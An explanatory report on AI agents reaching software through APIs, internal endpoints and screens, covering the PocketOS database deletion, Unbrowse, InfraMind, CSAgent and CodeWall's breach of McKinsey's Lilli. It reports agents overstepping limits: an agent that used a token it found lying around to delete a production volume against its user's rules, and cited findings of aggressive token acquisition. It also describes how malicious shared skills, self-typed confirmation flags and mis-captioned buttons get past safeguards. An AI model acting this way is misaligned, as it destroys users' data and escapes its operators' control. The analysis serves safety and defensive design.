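According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, which Railway keeps for 6, 27 or 89 days respectively. Customers can use these to undo a bad change to the data, but not to recover a lost volume if the backups are lost with it. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

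Storing backups elsewhere costs more, slows restoration, and creates a second copy of customers' personal data to protect. It also doesn't protect the backups from an agent if the same token can reach both places. Railway's API includes an operation for deleting a backup, so an agent with an account-wide token could have deleted separate backups one at a time. A copy is safe from the agent only when deleting it requires a credential the agent can't find. Railway's disaster backups may have met that condition because customers had no access to them.

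### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway made its API hold deleted volumes for 48 hours, as the dashboard did, and delayed the deletion of their backups too. A Railway employee confirmed the API change in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by another customer, sungkhum. The company also promised to reconsider how it presents the different tokens. Abdelwahab didn't announce tokens limited to particular operations, which would have kept the domain token away from the database.

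He also recommends Railway's MCP server. A customer logs in through the browser and chooses which projects an agent may manage, and the agent receives short-lived tokens that it never stores on disk. But an agent that finds an older token on the computer can still call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did, and skip the MCP tools and their warning labels. His claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server has a fixed set of tools is therefore too strong.

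### What the documentation did and didn't do

The deletion was an official operation that Railway listed in its public documentation with the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data". The agent did not need to discover a hidden endpoint, but it did find the token by exploring.

Nobody outside the session can tell how the agent knew the operation's name. It might have remembered the name from training or looked it up, and GraphQL services can list their operations on request. Removing the documentation page would probably not have prevented the deletion. The warning on the page didn't prevent it, and if the agent's explanation is right, the agent never read the page. A careful reader of the page would have learned that the deletion was permanent, but not whether this volume was the production one.

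Wang and colleagues found that a warning works better when it arrives while the agent is working. They took incidents in which each model had repeatedly caused harm, and made every tool's output include a note naming the danger and what it would lead to. Without the note, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in up to 62%. Repeating the user's rule left the rate at 67% to 80%, which is discouraging for anyone relying on rules like PocketOS's. Railway's API could have responded to the first request with a description of the volume and its backups, and deleted nothing until it received a second request.

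### Who should have prevented it

Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. He writes that Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from altering production, and that in December 2025 one of its staff had admitted to a critical bug in a mode meant to keep agents from making changes without approval. He says Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data on its platform.

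Railway's defence is that its API carried out the request because it had a valid token, just as it would have for a script or a command-line tool. This is accurate, and automated programs depend on APIs working that way. But Railway had already decided that logged-in administrators should have 48 hours to undo mistakes. It had no good reason to assume that the same people's scripts were free of mistakes, especially after the loss on 13 April.

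Others blame the customer. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that the real question was why anyone had given an agent production credentials "without a circuit breaker". Crane says he didn't know what the token could do and would never have stored it if he had. This partly excuses him, but he still left a credential for his company's live systems where the agent could read it, and relied on written rules to keep the agent from misusing it.

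Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released in February with Claude Opus 4.6, had reported that the model was sometimes "overly agentic" when coding and took risky actions without asking permission. Anthropic judged that none of the problems in the system card reached a concerning level. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another Anthropic report on the model that mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. Both behaviours closely match what Crane describes, so Anthropic and Cursor had reason to expect something like it. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from either company about its part in the incident.

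Better models reduce the risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, reports destructive behaviour rates in one group of coding tests of 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6 and 18% to 25% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. These rates come from tests, not daily use, but even the lower range is far too high to leave a database unprotected.

The simulations by Wang and colleagues also suggest that an agent's surroundings matter more than the choice among current models. Differences between the simulated incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, while differences between the five models explained 2%. All five models were recent, and older ones repeated some mistakes that these no longer made, so the result doesn't absolve model developers. But it supports fixing the API first, because Railway's 48-hour delay now covers a deletion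 by any model in any editor. It would also have covered the customer who picked the wrong volume on 13 April.

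## Unbrowse: calling the undocumented APIs behind websites

The operation that deleted PocketOS's database was in Railway's public documentation. Most websites have other operations that their owners never documented for outsiders, because only the site's own pages are supposed to call them. Unbrowse is a program that finds these operations by watching a browser's traffic, then shares descriptions of them so that other agents can call them without opening the page.

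### Why websites have endpoints of their own

Traditional websites send a complete new page each time the user clicks a link. Many modern sites send the page's code once, and that code then requests only the data it needs. When the bookkeeper opens the bakery's record in the invoicing program, the menus and layout stay in place, and the page fetches a few lines of structured text from an internal endpoint.

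*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026), which introduces Unbrowse, claims that every modern website has such endpoints. That is a slight exaggeration, because Unbrowse could not identify any on two of the 20 new sites in the paper's test.

Other software also uses this route. The documentation for Craft's agent recommends calling a page's internal endpoints to collect long lists, such as employees or orders, which it says is often 100 times faster than clicking through them. The research system *WALT* (2025) explores a site in advance and, without API documentation, turns its functions into tools that an agent can call.

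Agents may also do this without special software. Tyk's *If you don't give agents an API* gives a first-hand account of how Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork started to reverse-engineer the administration pages of a WordPress site to finish a job. Tyk sells software for managing APIs, so it has a commercial interest in the story, and a single anecdote can't show how often this happens.

### From browser traffic to a shared description

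When an agent asks Unbrowse for the bakery's unpaid invoices, Unbrowse first checks whether the same computer has used a suitable endpoint in the past 24 hours. If not, it searches a shared online index, which Tham and colleagues call a route graph. It ranks results mainly by how well they match the request (40%) and how reliably they have worked (30%). The rest of the ranking depends on how recently someone updated them and whether they have passed automatic checks.

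If the index has nothing suitable, Unbrowse opens a browser and records the traffic while the agent uses the site. Most of the traffic is irrelevant, such as images, advertising and visitor statistics. Unbrowse looks for requests that resemble API calls, for example because the reply is structured data. It might keep this one:

`GET /internal/invoices?customer=4182&status=unpaid`

Unbrowse infers from the request and its reply that the endpoint takes a customer number and a status, and returns a list of amounts and dates. It packages this as a "skill", which contains a written description, code to make the call, and a file of login credentials. The description and code can go into the shared index, while the credentials stay encrypted on the user's computer. Another firm that uses the same invoicing program could install the skill and call the endpoint with its own login and customer numbers.

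When a shared endpoint stops working, Unbrowse goes back to the browser and learns the site again. If Unbrowse can't identify any internal endpoints for a site, it extracts the data from the rendered page.

Unbrowse can log in by reusing cookies stored by Chrome or Firefox, and its endpoint for importing cookies is `/v1/auth/steal`. According to its instructions for agents, "if you're logged into a site in Chrome, it just works".

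Keeping credentials local protects them from other users of the index, but not from an agent on the same computer. The README (the project's introductory file) for Unbrowse (2026) warns that its daily log files are plain text and contain cookie values. PocketOS lost its database after an agent found a token in an unrelated file, and these logs could expose a user's logins to an agent in the same way.

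### Speed on 94 websites

Tham and colleagues compared Unbrowse with Playwright, a tool that controls a browser from a script. Each task was to retrieve a small piece of information, such as the number of stars on a GitHub project or the current weather in a city, and both methods had to return the same data. The researchers ran each task three times and measured the third run, when Unbrowse had already found the endpoint. They separately timed how long Unbrowse took to find an endpoint for the first time, using 20 sites that weren't yet in the index.

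| Method | Sites | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbrowse, endpoint already known | 94 | 950 ms | 630 ms |
| Scripted browser | 94 | 3,404 ms | 3,402 ms |
| Unbrowse, first discovery | 20 | 12,400 ms | 8,200 ms |

Unbrowse was faster on all 94 sites. It also managed to learn and publish a skill for 18 of the 20 new ones.

The comparison probably understates the advantage over an AI agent in one respect, because the browser script already knew where to find each piece of data on the page, while an agent would have needed time to read the page and decide what to do. The README's claim that Unbrowse is typically about 30 times faster than driving a browser may refer to browsers driven by agents. In the paper, 30 times was the best result on any single site, and the ratio of the means was 3.6.

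Other choices in the test favoured Unbrowse. The 94 sites came from its own index, and none blocked all traffic from outside a browser. On the nine sites with strong bot protection, the median speedup was 2.1 times, compared with 6.8 times on the unprotected sites. Every run used the same laptop on a home internet connection in Singapore. The lead author, Lewis Tham, founded the company that sells the service, although his two co-authors work at the National University of Singapore.

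The main limitation for safety is that the tasks only retrieved information, so the results don't show how reliably or safely Unbrowse sends messages, changes settings or deletes records.

### How many uses repay the first discovery

Finding an endpoint takes longer than using the page once, so discovery saves time only if agents use the endpoint again. The means in the table give the break-even point:

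Extra time for the first discovery: 12.4 − 3.4 = 9.0 seconds

Time saved by each later call: 3.4 − 0.95 = 2.45 seconds

Uses needed: 9.0 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 3.7

This is within the range of 3 to 5 uses that Tham and colleagues give. A few slow sites raise the mean discovery time. On a site with median times, two later calls would be enough. An agent that needs a price from a shop only once still loses time by discovering the endpoint, unless another agent has already shared it.

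### When an agent should pay for a shared endpoint

Unbrowse charges for searching the index and for installing a skill. Tham and colleagues argue that a rational agent will pay only if this condition holds:

total fee < expected cost of rediscovery

The right-hand side is what the agent would spend on finding the endpoint itself:

cost of rediscovery = delay + browser + model's reasoning + (chance of failure × cost of retrying)

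They put rough prices on everything except the delay.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Running the browser | $0.02–0.05 |
| The model's reasoning | $0.04–0.35 |
| Retries after failures | $0.04–0.13 |
| **Total for one task in the browser** | **$0.10–0.53** |
| Searching the shared index | $0.001–0.005 |
| Installing a skill, once | $0.005–0.02 |
| Site owner's fee for each call, if the owner has signed up | $0.001–0.01 |

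With no owner's fee, the first use of a shared endpoint costs at most 2.5 cents, while the cheapest browser task costs 10 cents. The condition therefore holds throughout the estimated range. Later calls are free. But these are illustrative estimates based on the prices of an older model, Claude Opus 4. If models become cheaper to run, browsing will cost less and Unbrowse will have to lower its fees to stay worthwhile.

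The condition also limits what site owners can earn. Suppose an owner charges one cent per call. After eight calls, an agent that paid the highest search and installation fees would have spent 10.5 cents, which is more than the cheapest rediscovery. An agent that finds the endpoint without Unbrowse can call it without paying the owner. Unless owners can block such calls, they can't charge an agent much more than rediscovery costs.

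About 70% of each installation fee goes to the people whose agents found or improved the endpoint. Unbrowse's instructions call this "mining the internet". Users therefore have a financial reason to publish as many useful endpoints as they can.

### Documentation that the owner didn't publish

What an agent learns from inspecting a site's traffic normally stays with its user. Sharing turns that agent's exploration into documentation for all the others, and the site's owner has no part in the decision. When Tham and colleagues wrote their paper, the index covered more than 500 sites and about 10,000 endpoints. A later talk announcement, NUS FinTech Lab's *Unbrowse agentic Web*, reports more than 35,000 verified routes and over two million requests from agents.

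The endpoints were callable before anyone shared them, so in Peng's terms sharing makes them more discoverable but no more accessible. Sharing also adds no server-side controls. For an agent with Unbrowse, an operation that Peng's audit counted as having no API can be almost as easy to call as a documented one.

Sharing may also help agents do things they otherwise couldn't. In tests by Pysklo and colleagues, documentation helped most with operations that were too new for most models to have learned about in training. Models are also unlikely to have learned much about a small company's internal endpoints, so a shared description could let a weaker agent succeed where it would otherwise fail. Tham and colleagues measured only speed, so their results don't show whether this happens.

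Renaming an endpoint would break the shared description but give the site's owner little protection, because the next agent could find the new address in the browser and publish it.

Users have some control over what they publish. According to the May 2026 instructions, ending a browsing session could start publication automatically, though users could turn this off or exclude specific sites. By June, according to the README, automatic publishing was off by default. But these settings belong to the user, so if the bookkeeper's firm publishes an internal endpoint of the invoicing program, the company that wrote the program may never find out.

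### What is lost without the page

An agent that skips the page loses the order of steps the page imposes, as well as the warning dialogs. Unbrowse's instructions tell agents not to jump ahead on multi-step sites, because they may end up with an expired session or the wrong product. The software also records hidden form fields and the steps each request depends on. This helps the request succeed, but it doesn't restore warnings meant for a person.

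As a substitute for the missing dialog, Unbrowse's instructions require the agent to preview any change with `--dry-run` and to ask the user before repeating the command with `--confirm-unsafe`. Some sites also require another option to indicate that the user accepts the risk of breaking the site's terms. These steps give some protection, and a careful agent will probably follow them. But the agent types the options itself, so Unbrowse can't verify that a person agreed. Railway's command-line tool has the same limitation when it receives `--yes`.

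An agent that calls undocumented APIs also loses advance notice of changes. A company that publishes an API usually warns outside developers before changing it, because their programs would break. It has no reason to announce changes to an internal endpoint, since it can update its own pages at the same time.

Unbrowse tries to detect such changes by calling known endpoints every six hours and comparing the replies with its descriptions. It does this only for requests that read data, because testing a deletion endpoint could delete data, so the operations that can do the most damage don't get these checks.

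A change in meaning is even harder to detect. Suppose `/internal/remove-customer` used to move customers to an archive, and the invoicing company changes it to delete them permanently. The company rewrites the warning on its page the same day. The endpoint's inputs and reply look the same as before, so an agent that relies on the shared description would keep calling it to archive customers.

### What the server still checks

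The server still checks authorization. A shared skill contains no credentials, so an agent has to use its own user's login, and a properly written server will refuse anything that user isn't allowed to do. But that login gives the agent an ordinary session, so the bookkeeper's agent has all her permissions, and its calls will usually look like hers in the company's log.

The biggest danger comes from rules that only the page enforces, for example by greying out a delete button. A patient attacker could already have found this flaw, but with a shared skill, an ordinary agent could break the rule without anyone knowing the rule existed.

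### Malicious descriptions

Tham and colleagues acknowledge that someone could publish a skill that sends users to a fake site or copies the information in their requests. They say Unbrowse defends against this by checking the structure of each skill before publishing it, lowering the ranking of skills that fail, and running everything on the user's computer, where the agent can inspect a request before sending it.

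None of these safeguards would reliably stop a competent attacker. The first check examines how a skill describes its endpoints but doesn't call the endpoints. A skill that returned the right invoices while sending a copy elsewhere wouldn't fail, so its ranking wouldn't drop. Inspection helps only if the agent does it and recognises the wrong address. The Unbrowse paper acknowledges that an attacker could publish a harmless skill and make it malicious later, and it leaves stronger protection to future work.

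The June README describes another defence: new submissions stay in a "shadow state" until something corroborates them. This should make crude attacks harder, but it would help less against an attacker who controls several accounts or waits until after the corroboration to attack.

A documented API avoids much of this problem because its description comes from the company that runs the server. With a shared skill, the user has to trust a stranger's description of someone else's software, and the skill includes code that runs on the user's computer.

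### Sites that have not agreed

The Unbrowse paper's main answer on consent is to let owners who register their sites charge for each call. It argues that this turns a potential conflict into voluntary participation. It also says that Unbrowse learns from normal browsing and doesn't get around login requirements, but accepts that sites whose owners haven't opted in "occupy a grey area". Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is also about who decides whether an agent may use a website.

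The answer is incomplete, because Unbrowse includes sites by default. Owners can sign up to be paid, but the paper describes no way for them to have an endpoint removed from the index. When it appeared, Unbrowse also didn't check robots.txt, a file in which owners list the parts of a site that automated programs should avoid. The paper describes plans to add this check.

The README makes the consent argument harder to accept. It advertises a test on a large social platform in which Unbrowse retrieved all nine posts it tried, although the site's anti-bot checks blocked a simple program every time. A site owner who installs such checks is presumably trying to keep automated programs out. The test doesn't contradict the claim about login requirements, because an anti-bot check isn't a login.

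Users have a reasonable case for this kind of access. The bookkeeper is entitled to see her own firm's invoices, and if the invoicing company offers no API, an internal endpoint may be the only practical way for her agent to fetch four hundred of them. The case is strongest for reading her own data, and much weaker for deleting records through an endpoint whose effects the company never described, or for publishing that endpoint to strangers.

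### The same discovery for owners

Site owners can use similar methods to find endpoints they have forgotten or failed to document. *APISENSOR* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reconstructs a list of endpoints from a traffic log. A company could collect this log at a gateway, a machine that passes along requests to several of its applications.

APISENSOR first removes requests for images, page code and other material that isn't part of an API. It then puts `*` in place of the parts of an address that vary, so `/internal/customers/4182` and `/internal/customers/5310` both become `/internal/customers/*`. Finally, it compares the inputs and contents of requests that share a pattern, and separates those that seem to do different things.

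Yang and colleagues tested APISENSOR on more than 10,000 requests they recorded while using six open-source web applications. They used source code and documentation to identify the 199 different endpoints these requests involved. On average across the six applications, 95.92% of the endpoints APISENSOR listed were correct, and it found 94.36% of those it should have found. The average score combining the two measures was 94.91%.

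The results for Dify, a platform for building AI applications, show why accuracy matters to an owner. APISENSOR listed 90 endpoints, of which 89 were correct, and missed two. An existing tool, mitmproxy2swagger, found the same number of correct endpoints but listed 219, so someone would have had to remove 130 false entries. APISENSOR had the best combined score on four of the six applications, and LogCluster, an older log-analysis method, did slightly better on the other two.

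Mixed traffic was harder for APISENSOR. When the log contained requests to all six applications, 98.25% of the endpoints it listed were still correct, but it found only 84.85% of the actual endpoints. Adding variations and errors to the addresses reduced the score combining these two measures from 91.06% to 82.95%.

The test also turned up working endpoints that were missing from Dify's official API reference. One of them manages the API keys of applications built on the platform. Yang and colleagues reported the gaps, and a core member of the project confirmed that the reference had not kept up with changes to the software. Dify's code is public, so nobody had hidden these endpoints.

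A company that runs a tool like this on its own website can compare the endpoints it finds with the official list. For each endpoint missing from the list, the company can check that the server verifies the caller's permissions, then document or remove it. A missing login check can be serious even on a documented endpoint, as when an agent found unprotected endpoints in the public documentation of McKinsey's chatbot Lilli.

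Recorded traffic includes only the endpoints that somebody has called. Yang and colleagues note that their method may miss endpoints that need a particular user role or a rare combination of steps. The 94.36% is a share of the endpoints in the recorded traffic, and the applications may have had many others. An owner has to look for these other endpoints in the source code, because one that no page uses any more may not appear in the log until an outsider calls it.

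## InfraMind: exploring industrial software through its screens

Unbrowse depends on web traffic that an agent can record and repeat. With the desktop programs used to run data centres, power grids and railways, an agent may have only the screen to work with, and one wrong click can switch off equipment. *InfraMind* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns such a program by clicking through it in a virtual machine, then uses what it learned to carry out tasks.

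Researchers tested InfraMind on two data centre infrastructure management (DCIM) programs, the open-source openDCIM and Schneider Electric's commercial EcoStruxure IT. Operators use DCIM software to monitor and manage servers, power and cooling. Programs like these are hard for general-purpose agents because many of their icons appear nowhere else. The software may also run on isolated networks, where an agent can't use a model in the cloud.

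### APIs that don't cover the work

Both products have APIs, and Lin and colleagues never claim otherwise. openDCIM (2023) introduced one in release 4.0.1. EcoStruxure IT is a family of products, and Lin and colleagues don't say which one they used. According to Schneider Electric, its Data Center Expert has had a public API since version 8.1.0. In a May 2026 forum thread, *API for Ecostruxure ITA*, users discuss the documented API of another product, IT Advisor.

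But some of Schneider's APIs have gaps. All the functions that EcoStruxure IT lists for its IT Expert API read data, such as alarms and measurements. In *How can I add a rack to a room not via UI*, a post on Schneider's forum, DCIM_Support (2020) asked for another way to add racks automatically because the API couldn't place them in a room. An agent still needs to use the screen for a job like that.

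### Click, compare, restore

InfraMind runs the DCIM program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state can be saved as a snapshot and restored later. On each new screen, it does the following:

1. It saves a snapshot.
2. It clicks one of the elements it has detected.
3. It gives an AI model screenshots from before and after the click, and the model describes what the element does.
4. It records the description and the screen that the click led to.
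5. It restores the snapshot and tries the next element.

InfraMind repeats this until it has explored every screen. An agent may not be able to guess that an icon of stacked bars opens a list of racks, but it can see the list in the second screenshot. It then stores the icon with a caption such as "opens the rack list".

Desktop screens have no web addresses to identify them, so InfraMind stores a written description of each screen and a numerical summary of its image, which it uses to recognise the screen later. The screens and clicks together form a map of the program.

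InfraMind then writes its own list of typical tasks, practises them in the virtual machine and saves the sequences that work. When it receives a real task, it finds the most similar saved sequences and follows the shortest successful route. A large model can do all this learning in advance, and a smaller one can then use the captions, map and routes on a computer with no internet connection.

### Results on 20 tasks

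The researchers designed ten tasks for each product, from checking for alerts to adding or deleting a server. Each agent attempted every task three times, with a limit of 20 steps, and people checked the results.

| Agent | Model | openDCIM | EcoStruxure IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTool | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Agent S2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Its own model | 43.3% | 20.0% |
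| InfraMind | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| InfraMind | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 76.7% |

Each product had only ten tasks, so a single task is worth ten percentage points. InfraMind's advantage is still large, and it doesn't come from a stronger model. When both systems used GPT-4o, InfraMind completed 80.0% of the openDCIM runs and OmniTool completed 50.0%.

Most of the gain came from practising tasks. Without the saved routes, the larger Qwen version's score on openDCIM fell from 83.3% to 50.0%. Without exploration as well, it fell to 36.7%. Lin and colleagues don't report how closely the practice tasks resembled the test tasks. If they were similar, the scores mainly show that InfraMind can repeat a rehearsed routine. That would be useful to an operator, but the scores would be weaker evidence that InfraMind can handle new tasks.

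These models are also old, and newer agents complete most ordinary desktop tasks without practising them first, although they may still need to learn what a proprietary icon does. The paper's conclusion mentions deployments in real data centres, but its discussion describes deployment as future work, and the paper reports no deployment results.

### Learning what a button does by pressing it

An agent exploring software learns what a button does by pressing it. If the button cuts the power to a server, the agent learns this too late, so it has to recognise irreversible actions beforehand. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) uses the term "irreversibility blindness" for when an agent treats "Confirm Delete" like "Next". It recommends quick checks, such as hovering over the button, before a consequential action. Hovering helps only if the program then displays an accurate description.

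Snapshots avoid the problem for anything inside the virtual machine. If the machine contains both the program and its database, the agent can delete every server's record, see what happens and restore them all. If the database is on another computer, restoring the snapshot won't bring the records back. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that the snapshot has to include the machine's memory as well as its files, because restoring only the files leaves running programs in a state that no longer matches them.

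A snapshot also can't undo effects outside the machine. *ACRFence* (2026) traces this limit to a classic problem in computing. If the agent restarts a real server, restoring the virtual machine won't recover the work that the server lost, so the copy should have no connection to real equipment. But then the agent may press a power button, see nothing happen, and record the button as harmless. Unless somebody also builds a realistic simulation of the equipment, the agent will learn least about the controls where mistakes do the most harm.

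On the live system, the agent sees how the equipment actually behaves, but its mistakes can affect that equipment. The system can also change while the agent is deciding what to do. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) notes that an action can be right for the screen the agent saw but out of date by the time it happens. For example, an agent might decide to switch off an empty server just before someone moves work onto it.

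### The three safeguards

InfraMind has a list of images of elements known to trigger dangerous or irreversible actions. It compares every element on a screen with this list and doesn't click any that look similar. Lin and colleagues don't report how many dangerous elements the list caught or missed, or how many harmless ones it blocked. The list also limits what the agent learns, because the agent never observes what a forbidden element does.

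The second safeguard is confirmation by an operator. Before InfraMind clicks an element, it compares the element's image with a database of sensitive controls. If it finds a match, it opens a dialog asking the operator to approve or reject the action. The evidence is one example in openDCIM, where InfraMind and UI-TARS were both told to delete a server. InfraMind asked for confirmation first, while UI-TARS went ahead without asking. The example shows that the dialog can work, but UI-TARS was doing what the user had requested. It doesn't show how often the dialog would prevent a mistake or interrupt an operator needlessly.

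InfraMind also uses a language model to check the user's request or the planned actions for risk. If the model finds a risk, InfraMind warns the user and asks for confirmation. The paper reports no test of this safeguard. Later projects offer ways to test or improve it. *OSGuard* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can tell unsafe actions, including actions on the wrong target, from allowed and merely irrelevant ones. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a model that predicts where an action on a phone would lead. In one example, the model blocked a malicious website before the agent opened it.

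*CORA* (2026) describes most existing defences as brittle rules, expensive judges or confirmations that slow people down. InfraMind combines all three, which should help when their weaknesses differ, but they can also share a weakness.

### A harmful button that isn't on the list

In a hypothetical DCIM program, an icon of two curved arrows reloads the readings on most pages. On the page for a power strip, the same icon switches every outlet off and on again, which restarts the twelve servers plugged into the strip. The forbidden list includes the red "Shut down" button and the bin icon, but not the arrows.

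An operator asks the agent for the power strip's latest reading. The agent had explored a copy of the software with no power strips attached, where clicking the arrows icon only redrew the page, so it captioned the icon "reloads the page". It now plans to click the icon to get a fresh reading.

The icon doesn't match anything on the forbidden list. It isn't in the database of sensitive controls either, so no dialog opens. The language model finds no risk in a plan to reload a page and read a number. The agent clicks the icon, which restarts all twelve servers.

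The three safeguards fail together because none has correct information about the button. Adding the arrows to the list would prevent a repeat but also block the harmless reload buttons on other pages. A confirmation step on the DCIM program's own server would work regardless of the icon.

### When the agent's notes are wrong

In this example, the caption was wrong from the start. A correct note can also become wrong when the software changes. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new versions of 20 popular phone apps. Only 44% of 176 tasks still had the same steps after an update. In the others, the new version added or removed steps, renamed controls or moved the starting point, among other changes.

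Their agent, SAGE, explores live apps on real phones, without snapshots. After each tap, it tries to return to the previous screen, and it restarts the app if it can't find a way back. It found an average of 148 different screens per app in 600 steps, compared with 54 for the next-best explorer. But going back restores only the screen and doesn't undo actions such as sending a message. Han and colleagues limited the damage by using test accounts, but a data centre can't easily provide a test version of its live equipment.

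To measure the effect of bad notes, the researchers gave agents correct and altered routes. They then compared the share of steps each agent got right with its result without notes. These are the changes for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points:

| Route in the notes | Ordinary training | Trained to judge notes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +13.1 | +20.4 |
| Correct start, wrong ending | −3.7 | +8.2 |
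| Missing steps | −1.6 | +9.0 |
| Leads to a different goal | −1.6 | +6.1 |

The agent trained to judge notes had to decide before each action whether to follow them, use part of them or ignore them. The training helped less on complete tasks. Two models attempted 144 tasks from three phone benchmarks, with a mixture of correct and altered notes. With ordinary training, the notes lowered success rates by 1.5 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. With training to judge notes, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.7.

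The agents were also much better at recognising good notes than bad ones. On real changes between app versions, they averaged 91.2 out of 100 for identifying notes to follow, 58.8 for partly reliable notes and 63.6 for notes to ignore. (These are F1 scores, which count both false alarms and missed cases.)

Han and colleagues counted wrong steps and failed tasks but did not measure harm. A wrong step in a shopping app may only waste time, but in a DCIM program it could restart servers. An update can also weaken InfraMind's forbidden list, because a redesigned "Shut down" button may no longer match its old picture. Operators would have to explore the program again and check the list after each update, even if industrial software changes less often than phone apps.

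### Rules applied outside the model

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, which checks each action against written rules before the agent takes it. A service in the operating system, separate from the agent's model, does the checking.

The rules depend on the user's request and the state of the system. In one of the paper's examples, an agent doing cleanup may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user wants a particular file deleted, the request must name it, and the file must not be critical to the system.

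When an agent clicks on the screen, the service finds the element at that position and looks up which function in the program's code the element triggers. The two kinds of arrow icon could therefore have different rules even though they look the same. The rule for restarting the outlets might require that the user asked for a restart and named the power strip. Since the operator asked only for a reading, the service would block the click.

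CSAgent is also more cautious about unknown actions. InfraMind's forbidden list lets the agent click anything that doesn't match it, while CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent to make a new plan when it has no rule for a function.

### What the rules blocked and what they cost

Gong and colleagues compared how often harmful actions got through CSAgent and through a system in which a language model writes new rules during each task.

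| Test | No protection | Rules written during the task | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (API) | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench (command line) | Not measured | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld (screen) | Not measured | 5.09% | 1.21% |

The paper's main result is that CSAgent blocks 99.36% of attacks, a figure based on the geometric mean of the three failure rates in the last column. AgentDojo tests agents with malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. For the other two tests, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that didn't fit them and counted how many of these the rules allowed. The screen result therefore shows that the rules can detect unsuitable actions, but the researchers didn't get it by attacking a working agent.

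CSAgent increased the time taken by 6.83% on average, but by 48.46% on AgentDojo. It also reduced task completion by an average of 9.33%. When agents were attacked in AgentDojo, they completed 53.75% of tasks without protection and 35.48% with CSAgent. One reason for the drop is that the rules treated websites and email as untrusted, even when a task depended on them. In these tests, a blocked action ended the task. In ordinary use, a person could approve the action, which would let agents complete some of the lost tasks but bring back some of the interruptions CSAgent is supposed to avoid.

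Gong and colleagues also give a proof that CSAgent never allows an unsafe action. For actions that are safe only under certain conditions, the proof defines "safe" as satisfying the rules, so it can't show that the rules are right.

### Who has to write the rules

The program's developers or a system administrator must write and maintain the rules. A language model can draft them from the documentation of an API or command-line tool, but for a program with a screen, the drafting tool needs the source code. In tests on Android apps, the drafting tool found nearly twice as many screen elements as AutoDroid, which explores apps by using them. Apps in the AndroidWorld test had an average of about 150 sets of rules each.

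A data centre that buys a closed commercial program usually doesn't have its source code, so it would need the vendor's help, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge could limit adoption. A vendor willing to write such rules could also enforce many of them on its own server.

Rules for the screen also don't stop an agent from performing the same operation through an API. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes linking every known route, including screens, command lines, APIs and MCP tools, to the effect it produces. A rule against restarting the outlets would then cover every known route that restarts them.

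An API could be safer than the screen for the operator who only wanted a power reading. According to EasyDCIM's *Version 1.29.0* (2026), the DCIM product added read-only API tokens in November 2026. An agent with only such a token could fetch readings but should not be able to restart the servers, regardless of its notes about the arrows. EasyDCIM still accepts older full-access tokens, and the change doesn't restrict them.

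## McKinsey's Lilli: an agent finds unprotected endpoints in public documentation

The agents described so far started with some access to the software they used, such as a login, a token or a copy in a virtual machine. On 28 February 2026, the security startup CodeWall gave an agent only a domain name belonging to McKinsey, the consulting firm. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, reports that within two hours the agent could read and change everything in the live database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform.

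McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. Consultants use it to chat with an AI model, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. According to CodeWall, more than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees have adopted it, and Lilli processes over 500,000 prompts a month.

### From a list of endpoints to the database

CodeWall's agent looked for parts of Lilli that anyone could reach from the internet and found the API's documentation, which described more than 200 endpoints. Most required authentication, but 22 did not, so the agent could call those without logging in.

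One of the 22 unprotected endpoints saved users' searches in the database, and it had a flaw called SQL injection. Many databases take instructions in a language called SQL. If a server builds an instruction by pasting in text from a request, the database may treat part of that text as a command. In the invoicing program, a flaw like this in the search box could let someone who should see only the bakery's invoices read every customer's.

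SQL injection is one of the oldest flaws in web software, and there are standard ways to prevent it. Lilli's server handled the values in a request safely but not the field names, which most security tools don't test. CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw for more than two years, and a widely used free scanner missed it too. The agent recognised it because the server's error messages revealed details of the database.

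The server also failed to check whose records a caller was asking for. The agent could combine the two flaws to read individual employees' search histories. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, describes the problems as classic application security failures that happened to affect an AI system.

CodeWall says an agent ran the test with no human in the loop and suggested McKinsey as a target. But CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had asked a model to find high-profile organisations that publish rules for reporting security flaws, so a person had already chosen the kind of target. The test used about $20 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

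### What the agent could reach and what it read

CodeWall says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and records of 728,000 files. The database also held the instructions for how Lilli's AI models should behave. CodeWall warns that an attacker could have rewritten these, for example to make the models give consultants subtly wrong financial figures. It says it tested only as far as needed to confirm each flaw.

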